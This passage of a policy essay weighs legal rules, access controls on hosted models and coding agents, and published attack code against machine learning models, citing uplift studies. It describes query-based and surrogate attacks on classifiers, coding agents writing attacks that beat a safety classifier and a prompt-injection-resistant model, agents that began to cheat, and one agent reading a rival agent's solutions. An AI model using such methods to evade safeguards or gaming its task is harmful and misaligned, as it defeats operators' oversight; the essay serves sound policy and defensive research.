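Such a rule does a poor job of separating good purposes from bad ones. A campaign group might send pairs of applications through the lender's website to find out whether the lender treats one district worse than another, while a competitor sends applications to copy the formula. If the terms forbid reverse engineering, both have broken them. Regardless of their purposes, both might face the same charge in Texas under the broader view, and neither would face it in California under the narrow view.

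This uncertainty can discourage honest researchers, who may not be able to afford a lawsuit even if they would win. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt the narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*, and argued that this would improve security because more people would test systems. The Court chose a narrow reading in 2021. Testers still face other risks. Narayanan (2020), in *Research summary*, notes that their paper does not cover other laws that might apply, such as those on intellectual property and wire fraud. A provider may also close a tester's account under its own rules.

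A more exact conduct rule would protect good-faith research and authorized testing, and punish people who attack a system to steal, defraud or injure. A prosecutor would then have to prove purpose, often from messages, payments and what the person did with the results. The campaign group could show that it published its findings and copied nothing else, while someone who sold the copied formula would find it harder to claim to be a researcher.

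### Tools made for crime

Some criminal laws also cover tools, so that the authorities can act before anyone uses them. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, covers programs "designed or adapted primarily for" certain computer offences, and it requires an intention that someone will use the program to commit one. It doesn't make authorised testing a crime. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code and section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act also create offences involving tools.

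PyTorch clearly falls outside such a test. Its developers designed it for building and training models, and an attacker who calls its gradient function hasn't adapted it, since the function works the same way for everyone. If the attacker combines PyTorch with a script and a list of stolen accounts, the combination might meet the test, but this wouldn't affect other copies of PyTorch.

An attack library is a harder case because its designers intended it for attacks. But attacking a model is usually legal when the attacker owns it or has the owner's consent. A library that comes with defences, documentation for testers and examples on public datasets has a lawful main purpose. If a fraudster repackages it to evade one bank's fraud detector and advertises it to thieves, the repackaged version is a better candidate for restriction, even though nearly all its code is the same. The test depends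 more on the changes, the advertising and the likely customers than on the algorithm.

The marketplace script comes closest to showing an unlawful purpose when it targets one company's filter. It might include login details for that company's website, create new accounts when old ones are suspended, and post the altered photographs as listings. These features help a seller much more than a tester, so they are evidence of an unlawful purpose. But the company's own security team might want a script that does the same things. And if Siva Kumar and colleagues are right that fooling a classifier isn't normally hacking, the offence may be selling the listed items rather than evading the filter. In that case, a law limited to tools for computer offences wouldn't cover the script.

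A coding agent passes the test as easily as PyTorch, because its developer designed it for ordinary programming, but the code it writes might fail. A seller who asks the agent for a script to get banned products past a named marketplace's filter has commissioned a tool for that purpose, and the request may be the best evidence of intent an investigator will find. The developer's position is less clear if it knows that many customers make such requests and does nothing. Someone who modifies a downloaded agent to remove its refusals and sells it to fraudsters has adapted it, and the advertising would again matter a good deal.

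In all four cases, a test of primary purpose protects general-purpose tools well but works badly for code with two realistic uses, which includes most research code. An author can reduce the legal risk by documenting permitted uses and testing only their own systems or those whose owners agree, but a criminal could write the same documentation. Courts therefore need evidence from outside the code, and gathering it takes time and usually requires a suspect.

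### Acting late, and against whom

Critics of conduct rules can point out that prosecution comes after the harm and requires an identified offender. Both problems are serious for attacks on models. An attacker who works on a surrogate model sends the target very little, perhaps only the finished photograph, so there may be few traces. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign leaves no account name. Local police may be unable to act against an attacker in another country, even after identifying them.

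In the marketplace example, deterrence depends heavily on the chance of being caught. A seller who runs a published script gains $485 after an hour's work. If the penalty is $10,000, a seller who cares only about money will be deterred once the chance of paying it exceeds 4.85%. A marketplace that knows its sellers' names and bank accounts might be able to penalize them that often. For an anonymous seller abroad, the chance may be close to zero, in which case even a very large fine would have little effect.

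Withholding the script doesn't require anyone to identify the seller, but it stops working once a coding agent can rebuild the attack cheaply. A fine still works almost as well as before. If the rebuilding takes $30 of the seller's time, the seller gains $470, ignoring the agent's price, and the chance of being caught must exceed 4.7% for the fine to deter the seller. Conduct rules therefore become more useful relative to withholding tools as attacks get cheaper to build, provided the authorities can find the people who carry them out.

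Governments can also act before the final attack. If one fraudster builds the script and sells it to 300 sellers, the police can prosecute the fraudster for supplying it without waiting for those sellers to sell banned goods. Suppliers who advertise and take payments are easier to find than their customers. Export rules go further by requiring exporters to question customers before shipping. Neither method works well for free software, because an author who publishes a script anonymously has no customers to question and may have no payments to trace.

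A delay in punishment matters more when the harm can't be reversed. A marketplace can remove a listing and refund the buyer, so a penalty a month later may be enough. If an attack recovers patients' records from a medical model, punishing the attacker won't make the records private again. Conduct rules alone are weakest where one attack can do serious, irreversible harm and the attacker is unlikely to be found. In those cases, someone has to prevent the attack, and the supplier of the model or the coding agent may be the only party able to do so.

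## The case for controlling access to models and coding agents

Supporters of access control would place restrictions on hosted models and coding agents. An attacker needs a model to attack, and one who can't program also needs an agent that will write the code. Companies often run both on their own servers, where they can refuse requests. By contrast, nobody can control access to random search, an attacker can rebuild a withheld script, and a fine deters only people whom the police can find.

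In the marketplace example, two companies could stop the seller. The marketplace decides what its filter reveals and how many photographs each seller may try, and the agent's developer decides whether the agent will write the script. Unlike a rule on publishing attack code, these decisions also affect attacks that nobody has published yet.

### What each level of access is worth

In the linear stop-sign example, someone who has the model's 10,000 weights can compute the altered photograph without sending any queries, and can also edit their copy of the model. If the owner hosts the model and keeps the weights secret, an attacker can do neither unless the weights leak. Without the weights, the attacker has to search for an altered photograph by querying the service or using a surrogate model.

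Hiding the scores as well may achieve less than owners hope. If the site reports only "stop sign" or "something else", the attacker can take the photograph, which scores +5, and another picture, which scores −5, and try blends of the two, halving the range each time. After 15 queries, the attacker has a blend that scores less than 0.0006 above zero. Raising one input by 0.06 now changes the label if that input's weight is negative and leaves it unchanged if the weight is positive. Another 10,000 queries reveal the sign of every weight, which is all the attacker needs to alter the original photograph. The total is only about a fifth more than the roughly 8,300 queries needed with scores by the search that changed one input at a time.

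Real networks are harder to attack because their decision boundaries curve, so a direction that works at one point may not work at another. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attacks using scores typically need fewer queries and succeed more often than attacks using only labels. Hiding scores also makes a model harder to copy. A thief can solve for the lender's formula from three probabilities, but would need many more approvals and refusals to find even the approximate boundary between them.

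The output itself is the hardest thing to hide. A marketplace has to publish a listing or not, and the seller can see which.

### Altering the scores

Some customers need scores. A doctor would treat a diagnosis with a probability of 51% differently from one with 99%. For services like this, Javeri and colleagues propose returning altered probabilities that mislead a search. Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities, and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. The defence chooses the returned probabilities ỹ, in place of the true ones ŷ, roughly as follows:

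minimise over ỹ: ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩, with ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The quantity in angle brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions, so a low value sends the attacker the wrong way. The limit ξ keeps the total change to the probabilities small. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall. The team's program solves a simplified version of this problem with an optimiser from SciPy, which an attacker could also use.

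Small errors can stop an attack. In the linear example, the attack fails if the altered scores mislead the attacker about 10% of the inputs, just as it failed with a surrogate that agreed with the target on only 90%. If the errors were random, the attacker could test each input three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the error rate to 2.8% and make the attack work again. Javeri and colleagues prevent this by making their alterations deterministic, so that repeating a query with the same picture always returns the same answer.

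They tested six attacks on small colour photographs, allowing 1,000 queries for each one. The defence reduced the attacks' success rates from between 80% and 99% to between 1% and 39%. The rate for random search with squares fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. The searches that still succeeded took only 11 queries on average, probably because some photographs are so close to the boundary that the search crosses it before the false scores affect it. A seller with several photographs of the same product could try each of them. The defence also made the model about 15% slower.

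The test against adaptive attacks was weaker. The team tried two on a larger image model. One averages repeated answers, which does not help against a deterministic defence, and the other reverses direction when the search stalls. The better one succeeded 30.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% and 36.2% for the best attacks on two rival defences. However, both methods came from earlier work on other problems, and nobody in these tests designed an attack specifically for this defence. Ordinary random search had already done better than either method, succeeding 33.8% of the time against the same model under one of the limits on changes.

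Earlier defences of this kind have failed that test. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) examined one called AAA, which alters the scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure over certain ranges. A search that alternated between lowering and raising the displayed gap reduced one model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. The paper's replacement defence kept another model's accuracy at 60.9% or more against every search tested. But the search that did the most damage was a weak one, since it left the same model with 58.1% accuracy even when undefended, whereas ordinary random search left the undefended model with 1.6%. A better search of the same type might do much more harm to the defence.

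Fu and colleagues also point out that their method has no effect on attackers who use only labels, since it never changes a label. The same is true of the defence by Javeri and colleagues.

Changing a model's probabilities to block attacks also makes them less useful to honest users. On 1,000 photographs, Javeri and colleagues' defence changed the probabilities by an average total of 0.58 per photograph, about twice as much as AAA. In a system with two labels, that would be like reporting a probability of 95% as 66%. The doctor would still get the right label but might order an unnecessary test. The campaign group that compares a lender's probabilities for two districts could no longer trust the difference between them.

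### Query limits and monitoring

A service can also limit how many queries each account may send. If a search needs 10,000 queries and the limit is 100 a day, the search takes 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the service checks who opens accounts. If a seller stands to gain $500 and each account opened under a false name costs $1, the seller can buy 100 accounts for $100 and still profit. If an identity check raises the price of a false account to $20, the accounts cost $2,000 and the attack loses money.

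More efficient searches weaken the daily limit, however strict the identity check. The square-based random search needed an average of 73 queries against one standard image classifier, few enough for one account to make in a day. A marketplace could set a much lower limit if it counted only rejected photographs, since an honest seller rarely has many. At five rejections a day, a 73-query search would take about two weeks. A company that sells image recognition to other businesses would find it harder to set a low limit, because one ordinary customer may send it millions of pictures a day.

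Delay is harder to get around with extra accounts. Random search uses each answer to choose the next query, so if the marketplace takes an hour to decide on each photograph, 73 queries in sequence take about three days. The attacker can finish sooner by testing several changes at once from different accounts, but this takes more queries overall. The delay also makes honest sellers wait.

An attacker's search involves sending dozens or thousands of near-copies of one picture, while most customers send different pictures. To detect such a search, the operator can store a compact fingerprint of each query and flag accounts whose queries are too similar. Fu and colleagues describe such systems as forcing attackers to use fewer queries, even if the attack then takes longer. Because an attacker can spread the near-copies over many accounts, the operator also has to compare queries across accounts,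 which means keeping customers' pictures or fingerprints of them. Monitoring may also flag legitimate customers, such as a photographer who uploads twenty shots of the same chair.

### How developers gate coding agents

The developer of a hosted agent can restrict misuse at several points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work on policies, training, tests for harmful outputs, and enforcement while people use the model. A usage policy prohibits certain uses, and training teaches the model to refuse some requests. A classifier, which is a separate model, scans requests and can block one before the agent answers it.

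Classifiers work poorly when harmful requests are rare and look like ordinary work. Suppose that an agent gets 100,000 requests for optimisation code in a day, 100 of them from attackers, and that a classifier blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 requests from attackers and 999 from honest users. A developer can block fewer honest requests by verifying who the honest users are and relaxing the classifier for them.

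Anthropic and OpenAI both did this for computer security in 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and offensive tools, but it is open only to organisations, for up to 75 people. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and those applying for the higher tiers must also show evidence of their work or credentials.

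An identity check doesn't help if someone later steals the account. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and in December 2026 it stops allowing long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. It normally keeps data on members' activity so that it can look for misuse. Members need separate approval to serve their own customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those customers prompt the model. Without such a rule, one verified company could give thousands of unverified people access to the model.

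OpenAI's stated principle for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme is that defenders should have broad access to advanced cyber capabilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The programme began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provide more proof that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals go through a government ID check, and since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without a passkey return to the standard level of access.

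OpenAI has also announced identity checks for organisations that want access to its latest models, whatever the intended use. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that one aim is to tie each developer to a single organisation. That would make it harder for one person to collect accounts.

### Whether the gates cover attacks on models

These programmes deal with conventional computer security. Anthropic doesn't mention attacks on machine learning models in its description of its tiers. IT Brief New Zealand lists the tasks for OpenAI's programme as checking vulnerabilities and patches, analysing malware and building ways to detect intrusions. Neither description shows whether an agent would refuse to write an attack on a model.

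Whether a coding agent's safeguards would catch a request for attack code probably depends on what the attack looks like. A program that disguises malware from an antivirus model plainly concerns computer security, as does a prompt injection that makes an assistant forward someone's email. A script that gets a seller's photo of a banned product past a marketplace's image filter changes pixels, reads a result and keeps the better picture, as many harmless image programs do. A classifier trained to detect exploits is unlikely to flag a request for that script unless the seller mentions the banned product. A developer also couldn't sensibly block every request for projected gradient descent, because students write it as an exercise and defenders use it in adversarial training.

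The agent might still refuse a request because of its purpose. A request to get banned goods past a named company's filter may break a usage policy against fraud or illegal sales, whatever the method. But this depends on the customer stating the purpose, and the code is the same whether or not they do.

An exemption for computer security may not cover researchers' work. Anthropic's programme adjusts only cyber safeguards and leaves others, such as those for biology, in place at every tier. A researcher who wants to test whether a chatbot's refusals hold up on biological questions could pass every check in the programme and still be blocked by the biological safeguards. If a cyber classifier blocks an independent researcher from writing an attack tool, the researcher can't apply for the tier that covers offensive tools, because that tier is for organisations.

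### Surrogates and open-weight agents

An attacker who works on a surrogate avoids most of the restrictions on the target. Once the attacker has used the surrogate to make a working photograph, using it on the target takes only one query, so altered scores and a limit of 100 queries a day don't prevent the attack. The small shop that downloaded its image filter is in a worse position. It can't keep the weights secret because they are already published, and an attacker who guesses which filter it uses can download them.

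Open-weight agents pose the same problem for access controls on coding agents. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of a six-to-seven-month lag in computer security alone.

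The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure, estimating that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. None of these estimates measures the ability to write attacks on machine learning models.

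On any of these figures, restricting access to closed agents delays the spread of each new ability by months. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A software company can use six months to find and patch its flaws. The time is less useful to the owner of an image filter, who has no patch to apply and could add rejection limits and human checks without the warning.

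Access controls also delay only those attacks that open models can't already carry out. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A script that runs random search on a photograph is much simpler to write. Suppose a hosted agent refuses the seller's request, and the seller turns to a downloaded one that needs five hours of supervision and $20 of rented computing. If the seller's time is valued at $15 an hour, the attack costs $95, still far less than the $500 it brings in.

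Companies that rent out computers could also refuse access, but this would soon stop working. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year. Nobody can withdraw an agent once it has been downloaded, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

Access controls are therefore most useful against attacks that need the newest closed agents, and against people who won't bother to set up an alternative. The second group may be large. A seller who gives up when a familiar website blocks a request is much like the seller who could run a script but not write one.

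### The cost to outside testers

Access limits can hinder testers more than attackers. The seller only needs to get one photograph past the filter, which might take 73 queries. A researcher measuring how often the filter fails might attack 1,000 photographs, which at the same rate would take 73,000 queries, or two years at 100 a day. Researchers therefore need an exemption from the company whose product they mean to criticise.

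Access controls on coding agents can also block defenders. A security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was analysing a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when Anthropic's classifiers blocked a question about what the worm did. The block message linked to the verification programme. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions were taking longer in late 2026. It also warns approved members that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

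Some testers will find it hard to qualify. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams for evidence such as professional certificates or a record of reported vulnerabilities. A university group that studies image classifiers may have neither. In an October version of the programme's terms, Anthropic also said it might turn down organisations whose main business is not defence, or whose legal environment makes them more likely to be forced to hand over access. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they could exclude capable researchers because of where they work.

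Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Testers who depend on that access have a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic's models. The neutral board that researchers proposed for early access to new models could decide on exemptions instead, if developers agreed to accept its decisions. It could also approve higher query limits for people who test image filters and lenders' models, who have no programme like Anthropic's to apply to.

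## How much published attack code adds

Restricting attack code only helps if some attackers would do worse without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. For attack libraries, it is the gap between an attacker who has both general-purpose tools and the libraries and the same attacker with general-purpose tools alone. If S is the attack success rate, then:

uplift = S(general tools + attack libraries) − S(general tools)

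Uplift depends on the attacker as well as the code. Suppose a specialist gets 95% of photographs past the marketplace's filter with a library and 93% without it, while a seller who can run scripts but not write them gets 80% past with it and 5% without it. The library's uplift is 2 percentage points for the specialist and 75 for the seller.

An author deciding whether to publish one more script needs a different figure, because the existing libraries will stay public either way:

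uplift of the new script = S(general tools + libraries + new script) − S(general tools + libraries)

This can be close to zero even when the libraries together make a great difference.

The most useful evidence on uplift comes from studies of coding agents. Agents are convenient subjects because researchers can start them afresh for each test. It is hard to test the same person with and without a library, since a person can't forget it after using it.

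### Agents against published defences

In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues released AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether an agent can break defences against adversarial examples by itself. It contains 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research code and 24 are exercises from an online course, which rewrites known defences as short, clean programs that students can easily analyse. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that alters the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level.

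Coding agents designed for other benchmarks broke none of the defences. The team then built an agent that worked in four stages: running the defence on an image, making the defence's gradients available, taking one gradient step, and repeating it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, this agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

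Most of the failures on real defences came before the attack itself began. With 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older deep-learning framework, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

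Some of these defences already had published attacks, so the team also tried giving the agent the paper describing the attack. Its success rate did not improve significantly. This is only weak evidence that publication adds nothing, because an agent that can't get a defence to run can't use advice on attacking it. The agent also received the paper rather than working code, and both may already have been in its model's training data.

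Scores rose quickly. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Their best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

In *AttackPilot* (2025), an agent attacked adversarially trained image classifiers, starting with a working script for projected gradient descent that it could edit and tune. On one set of small colour photographs, the original script reduced accuracy to 45.0% and the agent's version reduced it to 7.1%. The agent had similar success on two other sets of images but made no difference on a fourth. These falls are surprisingly large, since a model trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under expert attack. The classifiers may not have been very robust. The agent could get much more out of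 working code, but when it tried to turn the script into a more advanced attack, it introduced numerous bugs and failed.

### Agents that improve on earlier attacks

Agents had become better at writing attacks by 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents 33 published attacks on language models and their results, and asked them to produce something better. In each of about 100 rounds, an agent wrote a new attack, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and studied the result. People stepped in only if an agent got stuck or began to cheat. All the attacks required white-box access to the target.

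One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe so that another system can block the unsafe ones. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, developed its attacks using a single harmful request. On 40 requests it had not seen, its best attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. An independent run with the same agent reached 75%.

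The test used only 40 requests, and the agent's attack succeeded on 32 of them, compared with 19 for the earlier method. The team also reported whichever version of the attack from each run did best on the same requests, so some of the agent's lead may be luck, although the earlier method was likewise the best of 33. The abstract of a previous version of the paper by Panfilov and colleagues gave 40% for the agent's attack and at most 10% for existing ones. The lead in percentage points has hardly changed since then, but the earlier methods now look much stronger relative to the agent's.

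The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their attacks only on smaller models, with random text as the goal, and the researchers then ran the finished programs on Meta-SecAlign. An attack counted as successful if the model printed one harmless word. The best agent-written attacks succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned its settings with Optuna.

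The agent's advantage varied by model. Panfilov and colleagues also compared attacks on five smaller models by their loss, which falls as an attack gets closer to its goal. The agent's best attack had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method and 3.23 for the best untuned one. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the five models, some untuned earlier methods beat all of the agent's attacks.

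The hosted agents did this on ordinary subscriptions, $200 for Claude Code and $100 for OpenAI's Codex. So at the time of the experiments, neither company's safeguards prevented customers from using an agent to develop attacks on language models.

### Thirty-three methods or one

In the most relevant test for uplift, Panfilov and colleagues gave some agents all 33 earlier methods at the start and others only one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 with all 33 and 2.12 with one. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, reached 1.06 with all 33 and 6.03 with one.

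The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is roughly how likely the target model is to produce what the attacker wants. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 89%, and a loss of 2.12 to about 12%. The figures for GPT-5.5 are about 35% and 0.2%. Each agent did far better with the full collection.

With one method, Opus 4.6 still reached a loss of 2.12, which was better than the 3.78 that the best earlier method reached with its published settings, but worse than the 1.70 that method reached after tuning with Optuna. An attacker with this agent and a single old method could therefore do better than one who ran the best published code unchanged. GPT-5.5 spent most of its time adjusting the settings of its one method and made little progress.

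The agents given one method also had internet access, although nobody told them to look for other attacks. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a small model to use with it. The test therefore compared agents that were given the attacks with agents that would have had to find them, so it probably understates how much the whole public record adds. Both agents may also have learned about some of the methods in training.

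Other features of the test may exaggerate the value of the code. Agents with the full collection also got every method's scores and started from the strongest method. The researchers had already rewritten all 33 methods to run in the same program. Part of the benefit came from this preparation, which an attacker who gathered code from 33 places would have to do themselves.

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Against the OpenAI filter, the best earlier method had a lower training loss than the agent's best attack (0.02 compared with 0.13) but succeeded much less often on new requests. GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut that lowered its loss to 0.09 without producing a better attack, and that version did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned earlier method. The comparison between 33 methods and one shows a large benefit, but it apparently uses one run in each condition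 and measures only training loss, which can't be converted into an attack success rate.

An open-weight agent did as well as the best closed one. Given all 33 methods, Kimi K2.6 reached a loss of 0.24 on new targets, compared with 0.26 for Opus 4.6. Both wrote attacks that always succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Against a smaller version, Kimi's attacks succeeded 92% of the time and Opus's 84%. The team ran Kimi through a $20 subscription, but anyone can download the model and run it where no company can refuse requests. An attacker's results depend heavily on which open-weight agent they choose, since GLM-5.1 did better than the best untuned earlier method but worse than the best tuned one.

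### Why one study found no benefit

Carlini and colleagues found that a published attack paper didn't help an agent, while Panfilov and colleagues found that published attack code helped a great deal. These results are compatible because the agents got stuck at different stages.

In AutoAdvExBench, the hard part was getting other people's research code to run and extracting gradients from it. The agent using 3.7 Sonnet extracted gradients from 22 defences and broke 11 of them. A perfect gradient-based attack could have broken all 22, but the other 29 defences in the benchmark would have remained unbroken. A perfect gradient-free attack, which needs only a defence that runs, could have raised the total to 31.

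In *Claudini*, the agents did not have this problem. The targets were standard language models that load with ordinary software, and the researchers supplied a program that ran each attack and scored it. The agents only had to improve the attack itself, the task for which a collection of earlier attacks is most useful. They were also about a year newer and received working code instead of a paper.

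Published attack code should therefore help an attacker more against a widely used open-weight model than against an unusual system with its own software. The small shop's downloaded image filter is the first kind of target, while the lender's private model is closer to the second, because an attacker would have to put most of their effort into getting access to it or building a surrogate.

Panfilov and colleagues traced the agents' ideas and found that most of the improvement came from combining parts of earlier attacks and adjusting their settings. Fundamentally new ideas were rare. This explains why giving an agent one method helped so much less than giving it 33, since an agent with one method has nothing to combine it with. It also explains why tuning each method separately didn't match the agents' results. The team ran Optuna 100 times on each of 25 methods, and Opus 4.6 beat the best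 of those results by its sixth attempt.

The usefulness of old attack code weakens the case for restricting new code. The 33 methods appeared between 2019 and 2026, and people who have copies will keep them. In one of the two runs against the OpenAI filter, the agent's best attack borrowed from a method published in 2026, so withholding that method might have weakened the attack. But the other run produced the more successful attack, and its borrowed parts dated from 2024 or earlier. One was a general search technique described in 2003, long before anyone was attacking language models. The agent in that run could also read the 2026 method, so the result doesn't establish what it would have done without it.

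A cleaner test would remove the newest methods from the collection one at a time and repeat the run. If results barely changed, withholding the next method would achieve little against attackers who have good agents. If removing one method made a large difference, that would have been a good reason to delay publishing it.

The researchers published all the attacks the agents produced. They saw limited potential for serious misuse, because the attacks need white-box access and are not much stronger than existing ones. An attacker who already has the 33 methods could also rerun the process. GPT-5.5 averaged about 19 minutes a round, so 100 rounds would take about 32 hours, mostly unattended. GPT-5.5 was not the best agent in the study, but on this estimate, withholding the new attacks would delay a well-equipped attacker by a day or two, and someone without an agent or suitable processors by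 much longer.

### How little computing an attack needs

Governments sometimes use the amount of computing involved to identify AI systems that need closer supervision. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Attacks on models use far too little computing to reach a threshold like this.

Panfilov and colleagues allowed each final attack on the OpenAI filter 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in:

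(3 × 10¹⁷) / (3 × 10¹⁴) = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

The EU threshold is larger by a factor of:

10²⁵ / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million

About 33 million of these attacks would use as much computing as training a model at the threshold. The limit for attacks on the larger Meta-SecAlign model was 10¹⁸ operations, which would take the same processor 56 minutes.

The trials used to develop the attack also took little computing. While working on the OpenAI filter, the agent could use at most 10¹⁵ operations per trial. A hundred trials come to 10¹⁷ operations, a third of what one final attack uses, though repeating trials with different random starts would increase the total. Running the agent takes additional computing, which its supplier provides. One GPT-5.5 run with the full collection processed about 260 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, within a $100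 subscription.

The EU threshold applies to training models and wasn't designed to catch attacks, but the comparison shows why limits on computing can't replace limits on code or access. A data centre can notice a customer who rents thousands of processors for months, but it can't easily tell an attacker who rents one for 17 minutes from a student doing homework.

The researchers used better equipment than most students have. Each agent ran its trials on five data-centre processors at once, and the final attacks on the two main targets ran on processors with 192 GB of memory. People can rent such machines by the hour, so the cost would put off a casual user more than a fraudster.

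### An experiment with people and agents

None of these studies measures uplift for the people a restriction is meant to stop. The seller who can run a script but can't write one might do very well with a coding agent, or might not know what to ask it for. Testing agents alone isn't enough either, because Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still succeed against some language-model defences where automated attacks fail.

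A randomised trial could measure the uplift directly. Participants would try to beat a defended image classifier and a defended language model that the researchers had built for the trial, so that nobody could look up an existing attack. The goal would be harmless, such as making the language model print a particular word. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three levels of access:

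- general-purpose tools only
- general-purpose tools and the attack libraries already public
- general-purpose tools, the public libraries, and a new attack script that its authors have not yet released

Half of the people at each level would also get a coding agent, making six groups. Comparing the first two levels would give the uplift from existing libraries, and comparing the last two would give the uplift from the new script. Comparing people with and without an agent would show whether the agent can replace the code. The researchers would record the attack success rate on new inputs and the hours each person took, since code that only saves time can still change what a seller finds worthwhile.

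The researchers should analyse specialists, ordinary programmers and people who don't program separately. The argument for restricting attack code depends mostly on its effect on ordinary programmers, and an average over everyone could hide a large effect on that group. The researchers should also run agents without human participants at each level of access. These runs are inexpensive enough to repeat many times, and they would show how much the people contribute.

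Keeping the groups separate would be difficult. In one of the runs with a single method, the Codex agent found that a Claude Code agent was using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers had to restart the run from an earlier point. A proper trial would put each participant on an isolated machine with a saved copy of the ordinary software manuals and no internet access.

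Isolating an agent doesn't remove what it learned in training. For the unreleased script, the researchers can choose an agent whose training ended before the script was written, but every capable agent may have been trained on the old libraries. In that case, the trial would measure how much it helps to have the libraries' code at hand, and would understate the effect of originally publishing it.

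The trial would also need a lot of people. If 20% of programmers succeed without the new script and 40% succeed with it, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 people per group. Small effects on beginners will therefore be hard to measure, though they could matter if there are many beginners.

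If programmers in the trial did much better with the new script, and those with an agent gained just as much from it, the case for delaying such releases would be strong. If programmers with an agent did equally well without the script, withholding it would mainly affect people who have no agent. The trial could also ask other participants to use the script to find and fix weaknesses in their own model. Without measuring how much the script helps defenders, the trial could not show that publication does more harm than good, even if attackers benefited greatly.

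## Whether real attackers use these methods

A randomised trial could show what people can do with attack code, but not whether criminals would bother to use it. If criminals already get past machine learning systems in easier ways, withholding the code prevents little harm, no matter how much the code would help someone who tried it. Security specialists have argued about this for years, partly because hardly anyone collects the data that would settle it.

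### Blurred logos and hidden text

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) checked this claim against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

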